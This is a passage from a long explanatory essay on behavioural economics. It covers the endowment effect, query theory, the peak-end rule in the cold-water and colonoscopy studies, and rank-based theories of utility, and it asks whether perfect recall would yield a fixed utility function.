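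Owners and choosers face the same two outcomes, since each person goes home with either a mug or some cash. Someone with a fixed utility function over those outcomes should therefore name the same price in either role. Buyers are a poorer comparison because they pay with their own money and end up with less of it than owners do. In the experiments with choosers that Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, owners asked $6.89 on average, choosers wanted $3.05 and buyers offered $1.91.

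The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that losing something matters more than gaining the same thing. An owner who sells loses a mug, while a chooser who takes the cash only passes one up. In the simplest version, a mug is worth *m* to someone gaining it and λ*m* to someone losing it, where λ is greater than one. Choosers then price the mug at *m*, owners ask λ*m*, and buyers, who lose money to gain a mug, offer *m*/λ. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. If *m* is the choosers' $3.05, owners should ask about $5.96 and buyers should offer about $1.56. The actual prices were a little higher in both cases but fit the pattern.

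If λ were the same for everyone, an observer could divide an owner's price by it and recover a single value for the mug. People who ask a high price should then also offer a high one. But in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), Chapman, Dean and colleagues asked a representative sample of 3,000 US adults to price a lottery, with real money at stake, and found that buying and selling prices were at best slightly correlated. Perhaps this is because λ varies a lot between people, since a large λ raises a person's selling price and lowers their buying price. In that case, the observer would have to measure each person's λ before correcting their prices.

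Loss aversion also doesn't explain how the gap arises. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) note the lack of clear evidence that people react more emotionally to losses than to gains, and they favour an explanation based on memory.

### Owners and choosers start with different questions

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) proposed that explanation, called query theory, in *Aspects of Endowment*. The theory has four premises. People work out what a thing is worth by searching their memory for answers to several questions, such as what is good about having the mug and what is good about having the money. They ask these questions one after another. Answering the first makes the answers to the next harder to recall. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, while non-owners start with reasons to prefer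 the money.

Psychologists call this crowding-out "interference", and they had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to prices. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and has almost recalled their new phone number when the person on the line reads out the old one, and who then can't retrieve the new one. Weber and Johnson think that people usually ask themselves the questions without noticing, and that the task influences which question comes first. Someone picking one CD out of three thinks first about what they like in each, whereas someone rejecting one thinks first about what they dislike.

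*Process and Content in Decisions From Memory* (Zhao, Richie and Bhatia, 2021) describes three experiments in which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had people list their thoughts while deciding on a price for a mug. Owners listed more reasons for a high price than non-owners did, and listed them earlier. These tendencies also predicted how highly people valued the mug.

Lists alone can't show that the reasons cause the price, because an owner may settle on a high price first and then think of reasons to justify it. The experimenters therefore told people which kind of reason to consider first. When owners and non-owners each had to start with the kind the other group usually starts with, the price gap disappeared. Among people who didn't own a mug, changing the order produced a similar gap. So people can give an owner's price without having a mug to lose, which loss aversion does not predict.

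*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) found the same pattern in decisions about waiting. People are less patient when asked to delay a reward they could have now than when offered the chance to get a later reward sooner, even if the rewards and dates are the same. In the first of three experiments, participants listed their thoughts while considering when to receive a gift certificate. Those facing a delay thought first about reasons for having it now, and those who could speed it up thought first about reasons for waiting. The number of impatient thoughts, and how closely they clustered, predicted how impatient the person was.

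In the second experiment, Weber and colleagues set the order in which participants listed their reasons. The difference between delaying and speeding up appeared when participants used their usual order and vanished when they reversed it. The third experiment used an indirect test of memory, and its results supported interference as the cause. Without that test, the instructions themselves might explain the effect, because asking someone to begin with the case for waiting might hint at the answer the experimenter wants.

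But reversing the order only closed the gap. If order were the only cause, owners who started with reasons to prefer the money should have priced the mug below non-owners who started with reasons to prefer the mug. So either some participants still thought of their usual reasons first, or something besides order also raises owners' prices.

### How much of a framing effect depends on order

Ownership and delay are both examples of framing, which changes how a choice is presented but not its outcomes. In the best-known example, two programmes could fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people take the certain option. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most people take the gamble.

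In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) had people list arguments as they considered this problem. Those who read about lives saved gave arguments for the certain option earlier and more often than those who read about deaths. When the experimenters changed which arguments people began with, the framing effect weakened. Participants' reported emotions differed between the two wordings but were unrelated to their choices, which counts against the idea that the word "die" simply frightens people into gambling.

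Composto, Duncan, Johnson and Weber combined such experiments from 27 papers in a meta-analysis that appeared in August 2025. (Johnson and Weber helped to create the theory, so this was not an outsiders' audit.)

| Effect | *d* | 95% interval | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing on the order of reasons | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.41 | 11,202 |
| Framing on choice, usual order | 0.92 | 0.74 to 1.09 | 1,680 |
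| Framing on choice, altered order | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 | 1,720 |

The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among individuals. With a *d* of 0.34, a random person from the group with the higher average scores higher than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For a choice between two options, a *d* of 0.92 is roughly what we would see if 70% of people took the safe option under one wording and 30% under the other. A *d* of 0.39 corresponds to about 59% and 41%.

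Changing the order therefore cuts the framing effect by more than half, and the two intervals do not overlap. The remaining effect is still clearly above zero. Composto and colleagues also found that the order and content of people's reasons only partly explained the link between framing and choice.

If changing the order merely neutralised its influence, order causes 58% of the framing effect, the size of the drop. But if the experimenters reversed the order completely, as they did for waiting, it causes less than a third. Let *O* be the contribution of order and *R* the contribution of everything else. The usual order gives *R* + *O* = 0.92 and the reversed order gives *R* − *O* = 0.39, so *R* is about 0.66 and *O* about 0.27. Both estimates of order's share assume that people thought of their reasons in the order they were told to write them down. Anyone who silently ran through their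 usual reasons first would make order look less important than it is.

Some of the remainder may be sensible. Weber and Johnson cite work by McKenzie and colleagues suggesting that wordings which look equivalent can convey different information. Calling a glass half-empty, for example, suggests that it was fuller before. A person with perfect recall could reasonably still respond to such hints. Loss aversion may also explain some of the remainder, in which case better recall would narrow the gap between owners and choosers but not close it.

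### Do people misunderstand the pricing rule?

A rival explanation for the gap between owners' and buyers' prices is that people misunderstand the pricing rule, which involves neither memory nor loss aversion. Mug experiments often use the same rule as Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money bets, in which a random offer decides whether the owner sells. People can easily miss why stating their true value is best under this rule. Suppose the mug is worth $4 to its owner, who asks for $6 out of a habit of haggling. If the random offer is $5, the owner keeps a mug worth $4 and forgoes $5. A buyer who understates a price can likewise miss a purchase worth making. If this mistake explains the whole gap, effortless calculation would close it without any improvement in memory.

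Plott and Zeiler tested this idea in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005). In keeping with Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, they let people learn the task first. Earlier experimenters had used various precautions against confusion, such as anonymity, training and practice rounds. Plott and Zeiler used all of them at once and found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs.

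Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for lotteries under the same procedures, and pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data contained one too. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, had already answered a draft of this criticism. They wrote that the lotteries were only there to give people paid practice before the mug, and that many of the lottery prices showed confusion. In Isoni, Loomes and Sugden's data, about 23% of participants per round put the wrong price on a "lottery" that paid a fixed sum for certain.

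Some of the confusion followed a pattern. Isoni's 100 participants each priced four larger lotteries as sellers and four as buyers. Of the 400 selling prices, 29 were at or above the most the lottery could pay, and 7 were at or below the least. Of the 400 buying prices, 15 were at or above the most, and 56 were at or below the least. Plott and Zeiler suggest that people expect the high prize when asked to sell and the low one when asked to buy. They offer this as an alternative to loss aversion, but query theory would predict something similar, since a seller who starts with the good points of a lottery will think first of winning it.

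Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintained in their published reply that all the mug data counted against the endowment effect as a feature of people's preferences. Later results made that harder to defend. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate the original finding with the same kind of training and practice, but the mug gap persisted, even among participants who had never made a plainly inferior choice in the practice lotteries. A similar experiment with USB sticks gave the same result.

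Bartling, Engl and Weber (Roberto Weber, not Elke Weber of the waiting experiments) checked understanding more directly. They asked people to price something with a known cash value, so there was a right answer, and tested whether people could identify the payoffs from their own choices. Among those who passed both checks, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was still robust.

Confusion about the rule probably enlarges the gap in some experiments, but people who understand the rule also show a gap. It may have vanished twice under Plott and Zeiler's procedures because practice does more than teach the rule. Their participants priced lotteries as sellers and then as buyers, and someone who has just played both roles may find it easier to think of the other side's reasons. Nobody seems to have checked this by asking such participants to list their thoughts.

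### Which price would survive perfect recall?

Weber and Johnson call their general view "preferences as memory". They hold that people have a stock of experiences, feelings and earlier judgements, and that the price they give depends on which of these they retrieve. On this view, people neither build a preference from nothing each time nor store a finished one. The stock may be fairly steady even when the prices are not, which raises the question of what price people would give if they retrieved all of it.

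An invented example shows how the two prices might converge. Suppose someone starts from $4 for the mug, adds 50 cents for each reason to want it and subtracts 50 cents for each reason to prefer cash. They know four reasons of each kind, but they recall all four of whichever kind they consider first, and interference then leaves them only one of the other. As an owner, they think first of reasons to want the mug and ask $4 + $2 − $0.50 = $5.50. As a chooser, they think first of reasons to prefer cash and want $4 − $2 + $0.50 = $2.50. If they recalled every reason, their price would be $4 in both roles.

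But the surviving price need not lie between the other two, because owners and choosers may overlook some of the same reasons. Weber and Johnson observe that people can quickly say what a can of Diet Coke costs but struggle to name something that costs exactly $2.95. Memory seems to be organised around things rather than sums of money. In their mug experiments, participants readily listed the mug's good and bad points but hardly ever mentioned what else they could do with the money. If the person in the example recalled two other uses for the cash, and each took a dollar off the price, they would value the mug at $2, which is less than they said in either role.

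In ordinary decisions, people stop long before they have recalled everything relevant. Zhao and colleagues asked 2,433 people to list their thoughts on questions such as whether nuclear power is safe, and to stop as soon as they had decided. They listed 13,101 thoughts, or about five each. Someone with perfect recall might have hundreds of relevant memories, and would need effortless calculation to combine them.

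A person with every reason in mind still has to decide how much each one should count. In an experiment that Weber and Johnson describe, an online furniture shop's background of blue sky and clouds made people think of comfort, and they became more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive sofa over a cheaper one. A shopper with perfect recall would have thought of comfort anyway. The clouds would not change this shopper's choice if they only brought comfort to mind, but they still would if they also made comfort seem more important.

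Some evidence suggests that order can affect the weight of a reason even without interference. Hoch, whose work Weber and Johnson also discuss, asked people for reasons why they would and would not buy a product. People gave more reasons of whichever kind they listed first, and those reasons had more influence on whether they expected to buy. When Hoch put a delay between listing the reasons and making the prediction, the interference disappeared, but the reasons listed second now had more influence. So perfect recall could remove the cause that query theory identifies and still leave people with different prices.

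Faultless calculation would help only if there were correct weights to apply. In the example, the price depends on the starting figure of $4 and the 50 cents per reason, and query theory supplies neither number. It explains why one person gives two prices, and predicts that the prices will move closer together as recall improves. The reversal experiments are consistent with a fixed utility function, if the weights were there all along and interference hid their effect. They are also consistent with the view that people construct preferences, inventing the weights when an experimenter asks for a price.

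Even asking people what they intend to do may change what is in their memory. Weber and Johnson report that asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months, though people generally didn't remember the question. Perfect recall would let them recognise that the intention came from the question. They might then discount it, or decide that they had meant it.

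It is also uncertain whether owners and choosers should arrive at the same price. Weber and Johnson leave open whether loss aversion is a mistaken or a correct prediction of how an outcome will feel. If owners really would miss the mug, selling it brings a loss that a chooser who takes the cash never faces. Plott and Zeiler similarly suggest that acquiring and owning a thing can give it new features with a value of their own. On either account, the owner's mug and the chooser's mug would be different options, so both prices would be consistent with a fixed utility function. An experimenter could test the first idea by asking people a week after they sold their mugs whether they missed them.

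## Painful endings and good beginnings: choosing by how an experience is remembered

Asking people a week later whether they missed their mugs would help only if they could judge the past week accurately, but people often misjudge experiences they remember having. They may remember where they went on holiday and for how long, but be wrong about how much they enjoyed it. This is different from forgetting an option altogether, as people did with the hidden snacks, but it matters just as much when someone decides whether to repeat the experience.

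### Adding up moments or averaging two of them

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which is what the utility functions discussed so far describe. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". Researchers can measure it by asking people how they feel at each moment, or by asking them afterwards for an overall judgement, which is called remembered utility.

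The simplest way to get from moments to a whole episode is to add them up. If u₁ to uₙ are a person's ratings at n equally spaced moments, and d is the time between ratings, then

experienced utility = d × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain adding up pain over time with the example of a course of painful daily injections. Someone who has nine injections instead of seven suffers the pain of two more. On this view, extra painful moments can only make an episode worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this requirement temporal monotonicity and treat it as a logical principle.

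People's later judgements tend to follow the peak-end rule instead. The peak is the worst moment of an unpleasant episode or the best moment of a pleasant one. In its simplest form the rule is

remembered utility = (u at the peak + u at the end) / 2

The length of the episode does not appear in this formula at all, and psychologists call people's tendency to ignore it duration neglect.

The two formulas can rank the same episodes in opposite ways. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe a study in which people judged a stranger's unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill, from discomfort ratings that the stranger had supposedly given every five minutes. Two of the episodes were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more discomfort:

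| Ratings | Total (rating × minutes) | Average rating | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 75 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 95 | 4.75 | 6 |

The longer episode contained everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort, yet people judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the episodes, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and duration accounted for only another 3%.

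The plain average also slightly favours the longer episode here. Under any rule that averages, extra minutes of pain count as an improvement if they are milder than the average of what came before. So people could make this mistake even if they remembered every moment, as long as they averaged the pain instead of adding it up.

### An extra half-minute in cold water

Kahneman and colleagues ran an experiment in which people felt pain themselves instead of reading a stranger's ratings of it. In the short trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, but less so for most of the students. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand was used in each.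 The students expected a third trial, and chose which of the first two to repeat.

During both trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. The long trial's average then fell by 2.65 points during the extra half-minute. If the reading at 60 seconds was the worst, the peak-end rule gives a discomfort of about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one.

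Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose to repeat the long trial, even though the short one would have caused them less pain overall. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, as did five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. For those 11, the long trial meant nearly 50% more of the same pain, so their nearly even split is striking evidence that they ignored its length.

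Using the dial might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments. But when the experimenters repeated the study without it, 24 of 37 participants still chose the long trial.

These choices do not by themselves contradict a fixed utility function. Someone who always ranked painful episodes by the average of the peak and the end would have a complete, transitive and stable ranking. The choices would be inconsistent with a fixed utility function if the same student, after 60 seconds in the water, preferred a dry towel to another half-minute in slightly warmer water. Kahneman and colleagues believed that the students would take the towel, but did not test this.

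### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Doctors could use the same effect to make a procedure easier to face again. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this with 682 outpatients who needed a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This prolonged the procedure but made its last minutes less painful. The staff learned each patient's assignment from a sealed envelope they opened only at the final stage, so they couldn't have treated the two groups differently before then. The patients never learned which ending they had.

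| | Usual ending (345 patients) | Extended ending (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended ending lowered remembered discomfort by about a tenth. Patients who had it also ranked the procedure as slightly less unpleasant in a list of bad experiences that included two days in bed with flu. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the cold-water experiment, because the patients who remembered less discomfort had not, on average, suffered more. Multiplying average pain by length gives a total of about 97 for the extended ending and 99 for the usual one.

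The effect on later behaviour is less certain. Redelmeier and colleagues used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over a median of 5.3 years. In the extended-ending group 53% did, compared with 48% in the usual-ending group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the usual-ending group happened to include more people who were likely to return anyway. In that group 47% had already had a colonoscopy, compared with 41% in the extended-ending group, and doctors found something abnormal in 54%, compared with 46%. After adjusting for these two differences and for the reason for the procedure, they estimated that the extended ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 96%. This estimate is only suggestive, because they chose the three factors for predicting returns in the same data.

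The difference was clearest among patients with few medical reasons to return, with 43% returning after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one. Among patients with several such reasons, the rates were 72% and 71%. Someone whose doctor has found polyps will probably come back however unpleasant the first visit seemed, so return visits are a poor measure of what patients would prefer if the decision were only about comfort.

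### How well the peak and the end predict memories

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 estimates. The average of an experience's peak and end correlated with people's later judgements at 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), which accounts for about a third of the variation in those judgements. Duration had almost no effect, and the first moment and the least intense moment predicted judgements less well than the peak and the end did.

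However, Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well. The colonoscopy trial had a similar result, with patients' remembered discomfort correlating 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their worst pain and 0.33 with their final pain, but only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely on the peak and the end.

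The peak-end rule also seems to work best for short, intense experiences that people judge soon afterwards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* discusses earlier research in which the peak and the end predicted judgements less well as time passed, with the shift occurring between three and seven weeks. After that, people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. When people judged whole ordinary days, their average feeling, weighted by how long each feeling lasted, was the best predictor, and endings hardly mattered. If the way people summarise an experience changes over a couple of months, they may rank the same two experiences differently in June and August without having repeated either.

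### Boxes that start well

A single night may be enough to change the ranking. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies with 569 participants, using a "garage-sale task". Participants opened boxes and saw the objects inside one at a time, each with a value. Each box held 20 objects, mostly junk such as an old alarm clock, with a few better things such as a nice lamp (Duke Today, *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, 2024). Participants earned real money based on the boxes they chose. Every box was worth $5 in total, but the valuable objects were clustered at the beginning, middle or end of some boxes and spread evenly through others.

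Participants who judged the boxes soon after opening them strongly preferred those that began with the valuable objects. They also overestimated the value of those boxes, by about 10% according to Duke Today. In the six studies that tested people on the same day, Sinclair and colleagues found that participants' estimates for these boxes were on average 36 cents higher than for boxes with an even spread and 41 cents higher than for boxes that ended with the valuable objects. Whether participants had a more active or more passive part in the task made no significant difference.

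The peak-end rule predicts the opposite, since a box that ends with its best objects has both a high peak and a high end. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that the first moments would dominate some memories, and this may be such a case. Tracking how much money is in a box is also a different task from judging how much something hurt.

The boxes were all worth the same, so someone who was indifferent between them could reasonably have picked any of them, including one that started well. The estimates are better evidence of a mistake, because people who wanted money overestimated how much some boxes held.

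When participants first judged the boxes the next day, they liked those with a cluster of valuable objects equally well wherever the cluster came. They still seem to have preferred a cluster to an even spread, a preference that someone who added up the values would not have.

Better memory is unlikely to explain the improvement. People's memory for the objects differed greatly between the same-day and next-day studies, presumably because they forgot some objects overnight. If so, they judged the boxes more evenly while remembering less about them.

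Sinclair and colleagues also tested whether people knew which objects had been valuable. On the same day, the odds of correctly identifying a valuable object were about 43% lower if it came from a box that started well than if it came from one that ended well. The researchers suggest that people attach the value of early objects to the box instead of to the objects. An exploratory analysis found no relationship between how poorly people remembered the objects and how much they overvalued the box. Poor memory for the objects may therefore not have caused the overvaluation, and reminding people of what was in the box might not have corrected their estimates.

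Waiting helped only people who had not already made a judgement. In the last study, participants who evaluated the boxes shortly after opening them went on preferring the ones that started well. They seem to have remembered their first opinion and relied on it. Two people who opened the same boxes could therefore have different lasting preferences because a researcher questioned one of them a day earlier than the other. A fixed utility function over the contents of the boxes can't explain that difference. Asking people too early can change the choice a researcher hopes to predict, as with the question about buying a computer.

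### Which measure of a holiday predicts the wish to repeat it?

The peak-end rule may be less useful for an experience that lasts a week than for laboratory tasks, which last minutes. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students through their spring holidays, which lasted eight days on average. Two weeks beforehand, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip and how strongly they would feel emotions such as happiness, calm, irritation and guilt. During the holiday, they rated how they felt each time a handheld computer beeped, seven times a day. Four weeks after the holiday, they rated it from memory. About a week later, they said how much they would like to take the same trip again, imagining that they had not just taken it but still knew what it was like.

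The students remembered the holiday as more enjoyable than they had rated it at the time. They also remembered more unpleasant emotion than they had reported. Wirtz and colleagues think people forget the neutral stretches between notable events, so both the good and the bad parts stand out more in memory. Before the holiday, the students had also predicted more enjoyment and more unpleasant emotion than they went on to report.

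Students who had enjoyed the holiday more at the time were more likely to want to repeat it. But when Wirtz and colleagues put all three measures into one analysis, only remembered enjoyment directly predicted the wish to go again. Enjoyment at the time mattered because it shaped the memory. The students' predictions also affected their memories, so if two students had enjoyed the week equally, the one who had expected to enjoy it more tended to remember it as better.

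The ratings made during the holiday were the more reliable measure, since each student's score averaged dozens of answers, but they had no separate link to the wish to repeat the trip. With 41 students, though, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link. The students rated their memories only about a week before saying whether they would go again, which may have brought those two answers closer together. They also stated a wish without having to book anything. Still, asking a friend what they remember of a trip to Florida is probably a better way to forecast whether they will go back than reading an hourly diary of it.

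### Would perfect recall correct these choices?

The garage-sale boxes are the easiest case because there is a right answer. Participants wanted money, and anyone who remembered all 20 values and added them up would know that each box was worth $5.

When Kahneman and colleagues asked the students in the cold-water experiment which trial had lasted longer, 17 of the 32 correctly named the long one, which should have counted against choosing it. Nine saw no difference and six thought the long trial was shorter. But these answers correlated only 0.16 with the students' choices, compared with 0.80 for their judgements of which trial had been more uncomfortable overall. After comparing the two lengths, one student was heard to mutter, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Wirtz and colleagues add that participants preferred the long trial even after researchers had explained how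 the two differed.

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people remembered the duration but failed to use it, which can't be the whole explanation because the students also misremembered the pain. On average, they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. With perfect recall, a student would know that the first 60 seconds of each trial felt almost the same, but which trial seemed worse overall would still depend on how the student combined those moments with the extra 30 seconds. In the drill example, someone who remembers every rating still prefers the longer episode if they average the ratings (4.75 against 5), and prefers the shorter one only if they add them up.

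Averaging is a mistake if the person wants as little pain as possible. But some people may care about the order of events for its own sake, and for them adding up the moments would be wrong. The philosopher David Velleman defends a view of this kind in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), where he compares a life that begins badly and steadily improves with one that begins well and declines. Even if both contain the same total of good and bad moments, most people would think the improving life better.

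Velleman thinks that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and that people do not simply like upward trends. Suppose that someone has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy years. If the couple divorce and the happiness comes with somebody else, the ten years were wasted. If they learn from their troubles and become happy together, the same ten years were part of how they got there. Velleman thinks the second life is better, even if each year feels just as good or bad as in the first.

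Someone who agrees with him could remember every moment, add them all up without effort, and still make the same choice. They can have a fixed utility function, as long as it assigns a number to the whole sequence of events rather than to each moment separately. Like counting the diner's travel, describing the options this way is sound because it can be tested. People who value a good ending for its own sake should choose it in advance, as well as when they look back.

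The students in the cold-water experiment would probably fail this test. Nothing they said suggested that the long trial had an advantage worth the extra pain, and half a minute of slightly warmer water hardly changes the meaning of the minute before it. Kahneman and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a doctor prolongs a procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. They expect that few patients would agree to this beforehand, but that most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. They leave open which preference should count. A patient with perfect recall would gain little from the extra minutes, because he or she would remember the painful minutes as clearly as the milder ones at the end.

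Holidays would be a fairer test of whether people value the shape of an experience. An experimenter could show students all the ratings they had made during a trip, in order, before asking whether they would take it again. If students had merely forgotten the dull afternoons, their answers should move closer to those ratings, but a student who cared about how the week built up to its last evening would have no reason to change their answer.

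## Utility curves that shift with the amounts people have recently seen

Memories can also affect a choice by giving people something to compare an option with. A prize of £50 may seem large to someone who usually wins £5 or £10, and small to someone used to hundreds. A researcher who inferred utility functions from these two people's choices might conclude that they have different attitudes to risk. The researcher might also conclude that one person's attitude to risk had changed between two days, if that person had recently seen different amounts on each.

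### Drawing the curve from choices

A utility curve shows how much utility a person gets from each sum of money. Researchers draw one by finding choices that leave the person undecided. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay five cents for an even chance of winning a larger sum. One participant accepted about half the time when the prize was roughly 10.7 cents. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, five cents gives this person half the utility of 10.7 cents. Someone whose utility rises in a straight line would have been undecided at 10 cents. This participant's curve rises more slowly as the sums grow. Economists call such a curve concave, and a person who has one is risk-averse.

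With a larger set of gambles, researchers can estimate many points on the curve at once. Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, do this for choices between a safer gamble, which pays *y* with probability *q*, and a riskier one, which pays a larger sum *x* with a smaller probability *p*. Their rule is

P(safer) = b(q·u(y))^g / [b(q·u(y))^g + (p·u(x))^g]

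where *b* is a general leaning towards safety and *g* measures how reliably the person picks the gamble with the higher expected utility. (Apart from *b*, this is the random utility rule applied to the logarithm of expected utility.) A computer then searches for the utilities that make the person's actual choices most likely. Suppose that someone with no general leaning is undecided between an 80% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of £500. Then £100 must have half the utility of £500.

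If a person has a fixed utility function, researchers should get the same value for that ratio whether their other questions involve small or large sums. If they get different values, either the person's valuations depend on the surrounding amounts or the estimation method is flawed.

### Value as a rank among remembered amounts

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, predicted that the ratios would differ, because they think people have no lasting internal scale for money at all. On their theory, people can do little more than judge which of two amounts is larger and keep count of the results. Someone considering a sum compares it with the other sums on offer and with a few that come to mind from the past. The value of the sum is the share of these others that it beats:

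r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of amounts in the comparison, including the one under consideration, and R is its rank, counting up from the smallest. In an invented example, two people have different amounts in mind:

| Amounts in mind | Value of £50 | Value of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| £5, £10, £20, £30, £50, £100 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| £20, £50, £100, £200, £400, £500 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both people are offered a choice between £50 for certain and a 60% chance of £100. If they multiply each value by its probability, the first person values the £50 at 0.8 and the gamble at 0.6, and so takes the £50. The second values the £50 at 0.2 and the gamble at 0.24, and so gambles. Both would choose £100 over £50 if both sums were certain, since a larger sum never ranks below a smaller one. The amounts they have in mind affect only how much better the larger sum seems.

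Stewart and colleagues used bank records to estimate what sums people are likely to have in mind. In a random sample of a year's payments into current accounts at a large British bank, they found many small payments and few large ones. An extra pound therefore moves a small payment past many others but a large payment past hardly any, so £1,000 has less than twice the value of £500. The resulting utility curve is concave, even though the theory doesn't assume that people dislike risk as such. Small sums were even more common among payments out of the accounts. A loss of a given size therefore ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains, which would make people loss averse.

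Because people recall only a few amounts at a time, the theory also predicts that their choices will vary. Suppose that 70% of all the payments someone remembers were below £250. If five of them come to mind at random, all five will be smaller than £250 about 17% of the time, so £250 will have a value of 1. About 16% of the time, two or fewer will be smaller, and its value will be 0.4 or less. If every payment came to mind, the value would be 0.7 every time.

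Perfect recall would therefore make this person much steadier, but it would not give them a fixed utility function for money. The value of £250 would still depend on what they had earned and spent, and would change as new payments were added. Effortless calculation would not help either, because under the theory the person has only ranks to calculate with.

### Two curves from one set of answers

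Stewart, Reimers and Harris tested the theory in 2015 by controlling which amounts people saw. In one of their experiments, every gamble offered a 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% chance of a prize. One group saw prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, and the other saw £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500. £200 is larger than four of the other five prizes in the first list but only two in the second. Participants made 120 choices with the list of prizes at the top of the screen, and at the end they played one of their chosen gambles for 1% of its prize.

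As the theory predicted, the estimated curve was more concave for the first group and gave £200 a higher utility. In a similar experiment the comparison list was £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. With some lists the estimated curve was convex, as it would be for someone who enjoys risk. If these curves describe people's preferences, a researcher can make participants look cautious or reckless by choosing the prizes.

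Alempaki and six colleagues, including Stewart, then examined the result. They were economists and psychologists from different laboratories, and some were much more committed to the theory than others. They reanalysed five of the original experiments and ran 14 new ones, which gave them data from 1,880 people. The shift in the curve reappeared in seven of eight close replications of the original design.

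The next experiments fit the theory less well. Each participant answered questions from both lists, shuffled together. In some versions, participants could tell the lists apart, because a young British woman presented the gambles from one and an older North American man presented those from the other, or because one list concerned holidays and the other mobile phones. In the other versions, nothing distinguished the lists, so participants had only one set of amounts to compare a prize with, and decision by sampling predicts a single curve. Yet when the researchers analysed the answers to each list separately, they again found two curves.

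They measured the shift as the difference between the two estimated utilities of the same prize (or of two similar prizes), on a scale where £500 has a utility of 1. A few experiments varied the probabilities instead, and the averages include the equivalent difference from those experiments.

| Design | Average shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, one list each | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
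| Both lists, participants could tell them apart | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Both lists, nothing to tell them apart | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

The shift is about 30% smaller in the last row than in the first, so ranking might explain part of the original result. But the intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

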